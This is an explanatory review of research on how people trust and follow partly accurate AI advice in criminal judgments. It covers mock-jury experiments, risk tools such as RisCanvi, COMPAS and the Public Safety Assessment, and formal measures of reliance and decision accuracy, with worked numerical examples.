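# Does accurate AI advice make people trust and follow it in criminal judgments? How people rely on AI that is right only part of the time

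## The question and the terms

In several countries, judges and prison officials see a computer system's assessment before they decide a criminal matter. The system may estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, or how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. The assessment is advice, and the judge or official makes the decision. Some of that advice is wrong, so researchers in psychology, computer science and law have asked whether people follow a system more when it is more accurate, and whether they follow it more in the cases it gets right. Researchers have also studied these questions in experiments on verdicts of guilt.

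In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) put lay volunteers in a juror's position. A volunteer might read about a homicide and then read seven witness statements, five pointing clearly to innocence and two pointing to it less strongly. An AI system would then report a high probability of guilt, and the volunteer could press one button to confirm the assessment or another to modify it. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers chose its answers in advance, so they knew exactly where it erred.

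This case illustrates most of the subject's terms. The AI's report is *AI support*, an assessment by a real or simulated AI system that a person sees while remaining the one who decides. The person choosing between the two buttons is a *human in the loop*, someone who confirms, changes or rejects what an automated system proposes. *Trust* is the person's attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by asking. In their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked participants before the first case and after the last how confident they were that the system would assess guilt adequately. *Reliance* is how far a person's decisions depend on the AI's advice. *Compliance* is narrower and means giving the same answer as the AI after seeing it. A person who trusts the AI may still not comply, for example when seven witnesses contradict it.

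The homicide is an *incorrect case* because the AI's advice is wrong by the study's standard. It would have been a *correct case* if the AI had reported a low probability of guilt. A person who too readily confirms the wrong assessment shows *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, rejecting advice that is right, is *underreliance*. Older terms for the two mistakes are *misuse* and *disuse*, which *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, cites from Lee and See's work on trust in automation.

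Rejecting wrong advice does not guarantee a right answer. Participants who chose to modify the assessment could pick a high, medium or low probability of guilt. One who changed "high" to "medium" had not complied with the advice, but had not followed the witnesses either.

Agreement with the AI is ambiguous too, because a person may have reached the same view unaided. In an *advice-first* trial, the person sees the AI's assessment before giving a judgment. In a *judgment-first* trial, the person gives a judgment and then sees the assessment. Only the judgment-first order lets researchers see whether a person changes their answer after seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice either keeps the answer (correct self-reliance) or gives it up (over-reliance). A person who starts out wrong and gets right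 advice either takes it (correct AI reliance) or keeps the original answer (incorrect self-reliance). However, committing to an answer first may itself change how a person treats the advice.

People also form an impression of the AI over a series of cases. *Observed accuracy* is how often the AI has seemed right to them so far. It can differ from how often the AI was right, because a juror who misjudges the witnesses will also misjudge whether the AI was right. *Outcome feedback*, which means telling people the right answer after a case, would correct their impression. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls such immediate feedback unrealistic. A judge who releases a defendant may not learn the outcome for months, or ever.

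### What counts as right

Studies of criminal judgment deal with guilt, sentence length, or the risk of reoffending, and each needs its own standard for calling the AI right or wrong.

Studies usually judge advice about guilt by whether it agrees with evidence that other people have rated beforehand. Agudo and colleagues used a bank of three criminal cases with 15 witness statements each. An earlier group of participants had rated how strongly each statement suggested innocence or guilt, and the AI counted as correct when it agreed with those ratings. The defendants are invented, so no hidden fact about what they did could prove the standard wrong. But the method is less realistic, because it works best when the evidence points clearly one way, which it seldom does in a contested trial. For their second experiment, the researchers removed the ambiguous statements altogether.

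A researcher can compare the sentence length an AI proposes with the one a real court imposed, but another judge might have imposed a different sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though the cases were assigned at random. Averaging over many judges removes some of this variation. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. An average still keeps any error the judges share, so if they all punish an offence too harshly, an equally harsh AI scores as accurate.

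Predictions of reoffending are judged against the person's later conduct. *Recidivism* means committing a new offence after an earlier one, but studies usually count rearrests or new convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that many crimes never come to light, and that recorded crime also varies with police resources. They place more confidence in outcomes such as failure to appear in court, which depend less on policing. In Catalonia, one measure of recidivism counts only people who return to prison for an offence committed after their release, another adds those who serve a new penalty in the community, and a third counts any new court case, so the same forecast about the same person can be right under one measure and wrong under another.

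A defendant jailed until trial cannot reoffend outside or miss a hearing, so no one learns whether a forecast about that defendant was right. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American judges consult before trial, gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. According to APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the tool, only about half of the cases could be analyzed, because in the rest the person had stayed in detention or the data were incomplete. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same record, but judges may have jailed them for reasons that are not in the record.

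A risk tool gives a probability, which one defendant's outcome cannot disprove. If a tool puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 65% and the defendant does not reoffend, the estimate may still have been sound. To call the prediction correct or incorrect, someone must first choose a cut-off above which the tool counts as having predicted an offence. That choice depends on whether they think it is worse to jail harmless people or to release dangerous ones. The percentage of correct predictions can also mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

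### The tools in use

Most of the tools that produce these estimates are "AI" only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most use older statistical methods that attach weights to a list of recorded facts, and that few use machine learning.

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool, since 2009. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan justice department, describes two versions. The screening version uses 10 factors and rates risk as high or low. The complete version uses 43 and rates risk as high, medium or low. The tool covers five risks: violence against oneself, violence inside the prison, breaking the terms of the sentence, violent reoffending, and reoffending of any kind. The 43 factors include mental disorder, drug and alcohol use, lack of money, lack of family support and a criminal record in the family of origin, according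 to infoLibre's *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso está listo para reinsertarse*. The calculation also uses sex, age, nationality and legal status.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner about every six months and enter their findings into RisCanvi. About a hundred of the 750 daily users are validators, who check whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. Professionals in the justice system use the result when they decide on temporary leave, transfers between prisons and parole, but they may depart from it. In December 2024, 6,805 of the 8,488 people in the Catalan prison system had been assessed, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

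Outsiders know less about COMPAS, a prominent American tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, because its private supplier, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a weighted sum. Tools of this type typically use few inputs, such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. A human judge makes the final decision here as well.

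The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is much more open. It uses nine facts, which Fresno County, California, publishes: the person's age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier convictions for felonies, misdemeanours and violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the three results into one. Each jurisdiction draws up its own table linking the scores to conditions of release.

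A judge who reads a PSA report usually knows much more about the case than the nine facts the tool uses. APPR mentions the strength of the evidence, housing, employment, family ties, and the arguments of prosecution and defence. A judge who departs from the tool may be responding to information it did not consider, or may accept its estimate but decide otherwise because sentences also serve retribution and deterrence. So a decision that goes against a risk score is weaker evidence of distrust than a mock juror's click on "modify".

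### Two questions

The question of whether accurate AI advice makes people follow it can mean two things. The first is whether people follow more accurate systems more often. If one AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and another in 60, do people follow the better one more often across all cases? The second is whether people follow a single system more often when it is right. If an AI is right two times in three, do people follow it more in those cases than in the cases where it is wrong? *Calibrated reliance* rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right, across both systems and cases, so the answer to both questions would be yes. *Appropriate trust* is the matching attitude, which is to trust a system no more and no less than its abilities deserve.

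A juror can respond to an AI system's accuracy without catching any of its errors. For example, a juror who hears that the AI is right nine times in ten may decide to confirm everything it proposes. A rise in overall compliance also does not by itself show that accuracy has made people trust the AI more. A juror who ignores the AI's answers and judges well from the evidence will still agree more often with the 90% system than with the 60% one, because the 90% system more often gives the answer that the evidence supports.

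*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI, and treats difficulty in telling cases apart as a separate source of loss. An example in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much accuracy can vary at the same rate of reliance. Suppose that an AI is right in two thirds of cases and that people follow it in two thirds of cases. If they reject only its errors, they are right every time, but if they reject only correct advice, they are right in one third of cases.

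Researchers disagree about whether following wrong advice is always a fault. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) says that people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. On this view, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that a case where the advice is right and one where it is wrong may look exactly alike to the person, so it makes little sense to praise acceptance in one and blame it in the other. It would instead judge the person's strategy, which should be to accept the advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would alone. The objection is strongest for risk scores, where nothing in the file may reveal which low-risk prisoner will reoffend. It is weak in the homicide case, where people can read the witness statements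 and see that they contradict the AI.

A study that reports compliance only for incorrect cases answers neither question. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 25 of 150 participants went along with the wrong assessment. The rest may have read the statements carefully and caught the error, or they may have distrusted the AI in general and would have rejected correct advice just as readily. Compliance in the correct cases would distinguish these explanations, but for those cases the researchers reported only the accuracy of judgments that participants gave while the AI's assessment was off the screen. The figure also cannot be used to compare systems, because every participant saw an AI with the same error rate, and incorrect cases made up only a third of the total.

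*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how often participants followed right advice and overrode wrong advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants in one condition overrode wrong advice more often than those in another (43.8% against 35.4% of the time), but they also followed right advice less often (67.8% against 77.4%). The first group followed the AI less whether it was right or wrong, and was no better at spotting errors. Its rate of following right advice was 11.6 percentage points higher than its rate of following wrong advice, compared with 12.8 points in the second group.

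## How much to follow advice that is sometimes wrong

When a judgment has only two possible answers, such as guilty or not guilty, three numbers determine how often a person with AI support ends up right. One is the AI's accuracy, p, which is the share of cases in which its advice is right. The others are the person's compliance in correct cases, c, and in incorrect cases, w. A person can reach the right answer by following right advice, which happens in p·c of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − p)·(1 − w). Adding the two gives

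final accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

Overall compliance is the share of all cases in which the person gives the AI's answer, whether or not it is right:

overall compliance = p·c + (1 − p)·w

The first formula holds only when there are two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one then leaves the right one. With three possible answers, as in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the formula gives an upper limit.

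Two jurors can follow wrong advice at the same rate (w) even though one does better than the AI and the other does worse. Suppose an AI is right in two thirds of cases, and both jurors follow 20% of its wrong advice. The first reads the case files carefully, follows 95% of the right advice and is right in 90% of cases. The second distrusts the AI, follows only 40% of the right advice and is right in 53% of cases. Following the AI every time would have made each of them right in 67% of cases, which is 23 percentage points lower than the first juror's result and 14 points higher than the second's.

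Overall compliance does distinguish the careful juror (70%) from the distrustful one (33%). But it would not distinguish the careful juror from one who follows 70% of the advice at random and is right in only 57% of cases. The difference c − w can also be the same for jurors who differ in accuracy. It is 20 points for both the distrustful juror and a trusting one who follows 87% of right advice and 67% of wrong advice, yet the trusting juror is right much more often.

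| Juror (AI right in two thirds of cases) | c | w | Overall compliance | c − w | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 20% | 70% | 75 points | 90% |
| Distrustful | 40% | 20% | 33% | 20 points | 53% |
| Random | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 57% |
| Trusting | 87% | 67% | 80% | 20 points | 69% |
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 67% |

Rewriting the formula in terms of overall compliance, T, and the difference d = c − w shows why a study has to report both:

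final accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·T + 2p·(1 − p)·d

The first two terms give the accuracy of someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. The last term adds the gain from telling them apart. With an AI that is right two thirds of the time, ten more points of overall compliance (T) add 3.3 points of accuracy, and ten more points of d add 4.4. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same changes add 8 points and 1.8 points. So as the AI gets more accurate, overall compliance matters more and choosing which advice to follow matters less. T and d also constrain each other, since a person who follows all advice follows right and wrong advice equally often, which makes d zero.

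### When a person and an AI do better than the AI alone

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, similarly distinguish the quantity of reliance (how often people follow the advice) from its quality (how well they choose when to follow it). They prove that if people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy rises linearly as they follow more of it, and reaches the AI's accuracy only when they follow all of it. This makes many experiments harder to interpret, because an explanation or training session that makes people more accurate may have taught them to spot errors, or may only have made them follow a good system more often.

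To beat the AI, a person has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. Right recommendations are more numerous, so this is harder than it sounds. In terms of rates, the condition is

(1 − w) / (1 − c) > p / (1 − p)

To be more accurate than an AI that is right two thirds of the time, a person must reject its wrong advice at more than twice the rate of its right advice. The ratio must exceed nine if the AI is 90% accurate, and nineteen if it is 95% accurate. The careful juror rejects 80% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice, a ratio of sixteen. This juror would raise accuracy from 90% to 93.5% with the first system, but lower it from 95% to just over 94% with the second.

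Schoeffer and colleagues also show that nobody can be more accurate than the AI if their overall compliance is below 2p − 1, where p is the AI's accuracy. The threshold is 40% for an AI with 70% accuracy and 80% for one with 90%. If an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, only ten of its recommendations are wrong, so a person who rejects more than 20 must reject more right ones than wrong ones. The distrustful juror in the table is exactly at the threshold for a system that is right two thirds of the time, and could at best have matched its accuracy. Compliance has no similar upper limit. A person who follows too much advice can still be more accurate than the AI if most of the few recommendations they reject are wrong.

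A person can also beat the AI by luck. If an AI is right in six cases out of ten and a participant rejects one recommendation at random, the participant has a 40% chance of rejecting a wrong one and finishing ahead of the AI. If the AI is right in seven cases and the participant rejects three at random, Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance of finishing ahead at 18.3%. Participants in experiments on criminal judgment often see only a few cases each, so one person's success against the AI is poor evidence of skill.

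Schoeffer and colleagues propose measuring the quality of reliance with a score, Q, which places a person's final accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst result possible at their overall rate of compliance, to 1, the best. If an AI is 70% accurate and a person follows 70% of its advice, their final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. But Q can overstate how well people rely on advice when they follow little of it. The careful juror scores 0.89 and the distrustful one 0.80, although the gap between how often they follow right and wrong advice, c − w, is 75 points for the first and 20 for the second. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) had explained why in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. With a 70% accurate AI, someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong scores 0.7 when following 30% of it and 0.3 when following 70%. The AI's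 accuracy appears in the formula for Q, although the 2025 paper describes Q as independent of that accuracy and therefore suited to comparisons between studies. The difference c − w is safer for comparing groups, because its expected value is zero for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, whatever their overall compliance.

Real participants can fall well short of the careful juror. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on explanations by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right in about 67% of cases. In one condition, participants followed 86% of its advice and were right 61.5% of the time, less often than the AI alone. They rejected right advice in 10% of all cases and wrong advice in 4.1%. These figures imply that they followed 85% of right advice (c) and 87% of wrong advice (w), so they followed the AI's errors at least as readily as its correct answers. In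 an earlier experiment by Schoeffer's own group, the AI was right only 57% of the time. The baseline participants followed about 67% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, and their accuracy was two percentage points higher than the AI's. They followed much less advice than Liu's participants, and this helped them because they rejected wrong advice in somewhat more cases than right advice.

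### Deciding case by case

People don't know in advance which advice is correct, so telling them to follow right advice and reject wrong advice doesn't help. They can, however, compare the AI's chance of being right, p, with the chance that their own answer in a particular case is right, q. Suppose the AI's errors are independent of the person's. When the two disagree, the probability that the AI is right and the person wrong is proportional to p·(1 − q), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to q·(1 − p). The first is larger exactly when p is larger than q. So the person should follow the AI when its accuracy exceeds their own confidence, provided that confidence is justified.

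If a juror is right in 95% of clear cases and 55% of ambiguous ones, with equal numbers of each, and an AI is right in two thirds of both, the juror does best by keeping their own answer in the clear cases and taking the AI's in the ambiguous ones. The juror is then right in 81% of cases, compared with 75% without the AI and 67% for the AI alone. The juror's final answer agrees with the AI's in 97.5% of the cases where the AI is right (c) and 52.5% of the cases where it is wrong (w). Even the best strategy has a high w here because the juror has no better way to decide the ambiguous cases. This example quantifies the objection in *In Search of Verifiability* that accepting wrong advice need not be a mistake. A high w shows poor judgment only if the person could have done better.

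*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* turns this comparison into a measure. It counts reliance only in cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, since a person who already agrees has no choice to make. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how reliable the person and the AI are in each kind of case, and uses this to choose between their answers. The person's shortfall from this ideal divides into a *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and a *discrimination loss* (in the sense of telling cases apart, not unfair treatment), which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

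Suppose a judge and an AI each predict whether 100 defendants will miss a court date. They agree on 60 defendants and are right about 50 of them. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right 24 times and the judge 16 times. In total, the AI gets 74 right and the judge 66. Suppose also that a clue in the files splits the 40 disagreements into two groups of 20. The AI is right 18 times in the first group but only 6 times in the second, where the judge is right 14 times. An ideal judge would follow the AI in the first group and her own view in the second, and would get 82 right. Combining the two sets of predictions can therefore add at most 8 correct predictions to what the AI gets alone.

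The actual judge misses the clue and follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, chosen roughly at random. She can expect to get 72 right. If she followed the AI equally often but chose the best 30 cases, she would get 78. She gets 10 fewer right than the ideal judge, 4 because she follows the AI too often and 6 because she follows it in the wrong cases. The framework divides both figures by the possible gain of 8, which gives a reliance loss of 50% and a discrimination loss of 75%. The total exceeds 100% because she does worse than the AI alone.

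The division can mislead, however, when a person cannot see the clue. The best this judge could do then is follow the AI in all 40 disagreements and get 74 right. Under the framework, she would have a reliance loss of 100% and no discrimination loss, and would count as over-reliant. Telling her to follow the AI less would make her results worse, because she cannot tell the two groups apart.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies the measure to an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in which online participants read a defendant's demographic details, current charge and criminal history and predicted whether the person would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the profile, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the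 two groups. The reanalysis found that participants who judged first relied on the AI by closer to the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. If that is right, asking people to answer first may bring how much they follow an AI closer to the ideal without helping them see when it is wrong.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from an American law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either alone. The researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. According to the reanalysis, participants did over-rely on it, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the better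 of the person or the AI alone.

These figures depend on how well researchers can estimate the ideal. When every case file is different, a computer can fit the ideal choices to the known outcomes of those cases, and so treat chance outcomes as ones a wise judge would have foreseen. The framework's main analyses use this generous version of the ideal. Its developers report that their conclusions held under a stricter version, which groups similar cases together. For rearrest, where much of the outcome may be unpredictable from the file, the generous version is likely to overstate how much people lose by failing to tell cases apart. The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, which isn't true when a judge who was going to impose four years sees a recommendation of two and settles on three.

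Most studies of accuracy count all errors equally, but many people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The decision-theoretic measure can reflect this because researchers can weight the two errors differently. Schoeffer and colleagues also offer a weighted score, but their weights distinguish following wrong advice from rejecting right advice. A juror can convict an innocent defendant either way, so a study of verdicts would need to report c and w separately for advice that points to guilt and advice that points to innocence.

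### Agreement and influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue that researchers have often counted people as relying on an AI when those people may have agreed with it before seeing its advice. They propose an Influence Index, which measures how much a person's agreement with the AI changes after they see its advice, corrected for agreement expected by chance. The index is zero if the advice leaves agreement unchanged.

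They tried it on four medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. In the first, 12 radiologists examined 120 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In another, 21 doctors and other medical staff read 20 heart traces with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The final diagnoses matched the AI's at similar rates, 71% for the scans and 79% for the heart traces, but the Influence Index was zero for the scans and 0.18 for the heart traces. The radiologists, who were right 79% of the time on their own, agreed with the AI mostly because both were usually right.

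Taken alone, w can greatly overstate automation bias. In the heart-trace study, the published rates of agreement and error imply that participants' final answers matched about 82% of the right advice and 71% of the wrong advice, so w was 71%. But participants changed their answers in only about 10% of cases, mostly towards right advice. Their final answers matched wrong advice in about 21% of all cases, but they changed their answers towards wrong advice in only roughly 1.5%. Most of the errors they shared with the AI were ones they had made before seeing its advice. Mock-jury studies that show the advice first need a comparison group that judges the same cases without the AI to make a similar check.

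The Influence Index rises when people move towards the AI, whether or not the advice is right, so it has to be read alongside a measure of accuracy. Campagner and colleagues also report a separate score for appropriate reliance. When a person and the AI were both right from the start, this score counts the case as appropriate only if the person became more confident, which a radiologist who was already fully confident could not do. This helps to explain why the scan study scored only 0.28 although the radiologists were right in about four cases out of five. The highest Influence Index of the four, 0.27, is based on very little data, from seven orthopaedists who judged 12 X-rays each.

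### Learning accuracy from outcomes

A person who wants to follow the AI when p exceeds q has to know p. Someone who gets outcome feedback can estimate p by counting how often the AI was right, but the estimate stays rough until they have seen many cases. Suppose a juror starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then learns that the AI was right in 6 of 9 cases, as might happen with a simulated system that is right 66% of the time. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the accuracies that better predict this result. The juror's average estimate becomes (6 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 64%, with a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies between 35% and 88%, and a 17% chance that the AI is no better than a coin toss.

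Nine cases are enough for a rough comparison of accuracy. An AI that is right 60% of the time is between five and six times as likely to get exactly six of nine cases right as one that is right 90% of the time. Finer distinctions need many more cases. Even after an AI gets 60 of 90 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 76%. A juror making a single decision can act on the average estimate, but the width of the range matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on one system more than another.

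Prior beliefs also matter. Suppose another juror starts out as confident in the AI as if they had already seen it get 18 of 20 cases right. After the same nine cases, this juror's estimate of its accuracy falls only from 90% to 83%. Two people can therefore see the same record, update correctly and still differ by almost 20 points on how far to follow the system. Differences in compliance between participants are not by themselves evidence that some failed to learn.

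The calculation assumes that people remember and count accurately, but their estimates of a system's accuracy can also depend on what they did during the task. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) had participants review images with a simulated system and estimate its accuracy after each round. Those who gave feedback, supposedly to help the system improve, rated it as slightly less accurate than those who did not, after adjusting for its actual accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) also asked for estimates and told participants not to count the right and wrong answers. In one of its analyses, giving feedback made no significant difference to estimated accuracy or trust, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

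### Learning accuracy from agreement

Without outcome feedback, a person can only notice how often the AI agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) models people in this position as treating agreement as a sign that the adviser is right. This can work, because two people who are both usually right will usually agree. Let h be the person's own accuracy. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

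agreement = h·p + (1 − h)·(1 − p)

How much agreement reveals about the AI depends on how good the person is.

| Person's own accuracy (h) | Agreement with a 66% accurate AI | Agreement with a 90% accurate AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64.4% | 86.0% | 21.6 points |
| 70% | 56.4% | 66.0% | 9.6 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |

A juror who is right 95% of the time sees most of the 24-point difference between the two systems, while one who is right 70% of the time sees less than half of it. Over nine cases, the second juror would agree with the weaker system about 5.1 times on average and with the stronger one about 5.9 times, a difference of less than one case. A juror who is right 50% of the time would agree equally often with any AI, however accurate, and so could learn nothing about a system's accuracy from agreement, however long they watched it.

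Judging a good system by agreement also makes it look worse than it is. A juror who is right 70% of the time and treats every disagreement as the AI's mistake will take a 90% accurate system for a 66% accurate one. The people who need the AI most are therefore the least able to discover that they need it. Jurors who know which cases are clear can partly correct for this by counting agreement only in those cases. The comparison then works as in the first row of the table, even if their accuracy over all cases is much lower. But this tests the AI only on clear cases, and it may do worse on hard ones.

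Independence is a strong assumption for criminal cases. If a confident witness is mistaken, the juror and the AI may both believe the witness, and they will then agree because both are wrong. Let k stand for how far being right tends to coincide in the two (in statistics, the covariance). Agreement then becomes

agreement = h·p + (1 − h)·(1 − p) + 2k

When k is positive, the two agree more often than you would expect from their accuracy alone. A juror who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will then be most reassured when the same misleading evidence has led both to the wrong answer.

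The medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed allow a rough test of the assumption that people and AI make errors independently. For the knee scans, independent errors would have led radiologists to agree with the AI in 67% of cases before they saw its advice. The published figures imply about 71%, which is fairly close. For the heart traces, independent errors would have produced 52% agreement, but the published figures imply about 69%. Participants were right on only 56% of the traces, so they would have agreed with a perfect AI only 56% of the time. They and the AI must therefore have tended to go wrong on the same traces. In both studies the researchers set the AI's accuracy themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real systems share people's errors. But they show that a person can agree with an AI in more than two thirds of cases and still have no sound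 basis for judging how accurate it is.

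## Mock-jury experiments in which some AI verdicts are wrong

In both their mock-jury experiments, Agudo and colleagues used a fictitious AI that was wrong in a third of the cases. They did not tell participants how accurate it was, because officials who use such systems usually do not know either.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether it matters if the person or the AI judges first. They say that in public offices, the system gives its assessment and an official then confirms or changes it. They expected people to judge more accurately, and to follow fewer of the AI's errors, if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

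### Three cases, the last one wrong

The first experiment had 150 participants, all Spanish nationals recruited online. Each judged a homicide, a case of threats and a case of trespassing, in random order. In every case, all seven witness statements supported the same verdict. The AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases each participant saw and contradicted them in the third, so participants had some reason to trust it before it made a mistake.

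The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. The 76 people in the advice-first group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment after it had left the screen. The 74 people in the judgment-first group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it. Only the advice-first group had seen the AI's assessment of that case when they gave their own judgment, so comparing the two groups' own judgments shows how the advice affected them.

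| Own judgment, with the AI off the screen | Judgment first (advice not yet seen) | Advice first (advice already seen) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both correct cases | 35.1% (26 of 74) | 63.2% (48 of 76) |
| Right in the incorrect case | 66.2% (49 of 74) | 36.8% (28 of 76) |

Correct advice made people more accurate and wrong advice made them less accurate, and both differences were statistically significant. But the two rows are scored differently. For the two cases where the AI was correct, Agudo and colleagues counted a person as right only if both answers were right. That is probably why the judgment-first group scored much lower on those cases. People in that group could not know which case the AI would get wrong, so they should have done about equally well in all three.

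The figures can be roughly compared by converting them to accuracy per case. People who had not yet seen any advice were right in both cases 35.1% of the time, which means they were right in each about 59% of the time if success in one case is independent of success in the other. The same conversion gives 79% for the advice-first group. On these estimates, correct advice raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points per case and wrong advice lowered it by about 29. Because the advice was correct in two of the three cases, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Over all three cases, the advice-first group was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had not yet seen advice, so the advice did not make the group less accurate overall. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right in 67% of cases.

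### Rejecting the AI without being right

Only 16.7% of participants complied with the wrong assessment, including those who pressed "modify" but then chose the same level of guilt as the AI. Most participants still got the case wrong, because many who rejected the AI's "high" or "low" chose "medium" instead. The number who did so can be worked out from the published counts, since there were only three possible answers.

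| Answer in the incorrect case, with the AI on the screen | Advice first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |
| "Medium" | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |
| The answer the witnesses supported | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |

"Medium" was the most common answer in the advice-first group and tied for the most common in the judgment-first group. A study measuring only compliance would have counted all 67 people who chose "medium" as resisting the error.

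Some people who had already given the right answer also changed it after seeing wrong advice. In the judgment-first group, 49 of 74 people were right before they saw the AI's assessment and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a right answer. At most ten of them can have adopted the AI's answer, so at least seven moved to "medium". Some may have changed their minds regardless of the AI. Agudo and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no group that answered twice without seeing the AI's assessment in between.

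Choosing "medium" may have been reasonable. People who had not seen the advice were right about two thirds of the time in this case, and the AI was right in two thirds of its cases. If their errors were independent, a person who knew both figures would put the probability of guilt at about one half. The participants did not know these figures, and most of the statements they had read were clear. But the scoring counts every compromise as an error, even one that a careful person might make.

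The harm the compromise would do in a real trial depends on its direction. Where a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a juror who moves from "low" to "medium" would still acquit an innocent defendant, but a juror who moves from "high" to "medium" would probably acquit a guilty one.

### Nine clearer cases

For the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues recruited 260 Spanish speakers, most from Mexico or Spain, and registered their plan in advance. Each participant judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three, though never in the first. The researchers drafted six new cases with ChatGPT, and 52 volunteers rated the witness statements. Each case now had five statements, all clear. Participants still confirmed or modified the AI's assessment on the three-level scale, but gave their own judgment of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100.

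| Witnesses point to | AI's assessment | Judgment first (advice not yet seen) | Advice first (advice already seen) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Low (right) | 18.9 | 16.9 | −2.0 |
| Innocence | High (wrong) | 18.1 | 28.2 | +10.1 |
| Guilt | High (right) | 77.8 | 81.3 | +3.5 |
| Guilt | Low (wrong) | 79.8 | 70.8 | −9.0 |

Wrong advice again moved judgments away from the witness testimony, by 9 or 10 points. The benefit of right advice was only 2 to 3.5 points and did not clearly replicate. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but a test covering innocent and guilty defendants together found an effect in the expected direction (p = 0.022). Agudo and colleagues conclude that right advice is less beneficial than it may seem, while wrong advice is critical because it increases human error.

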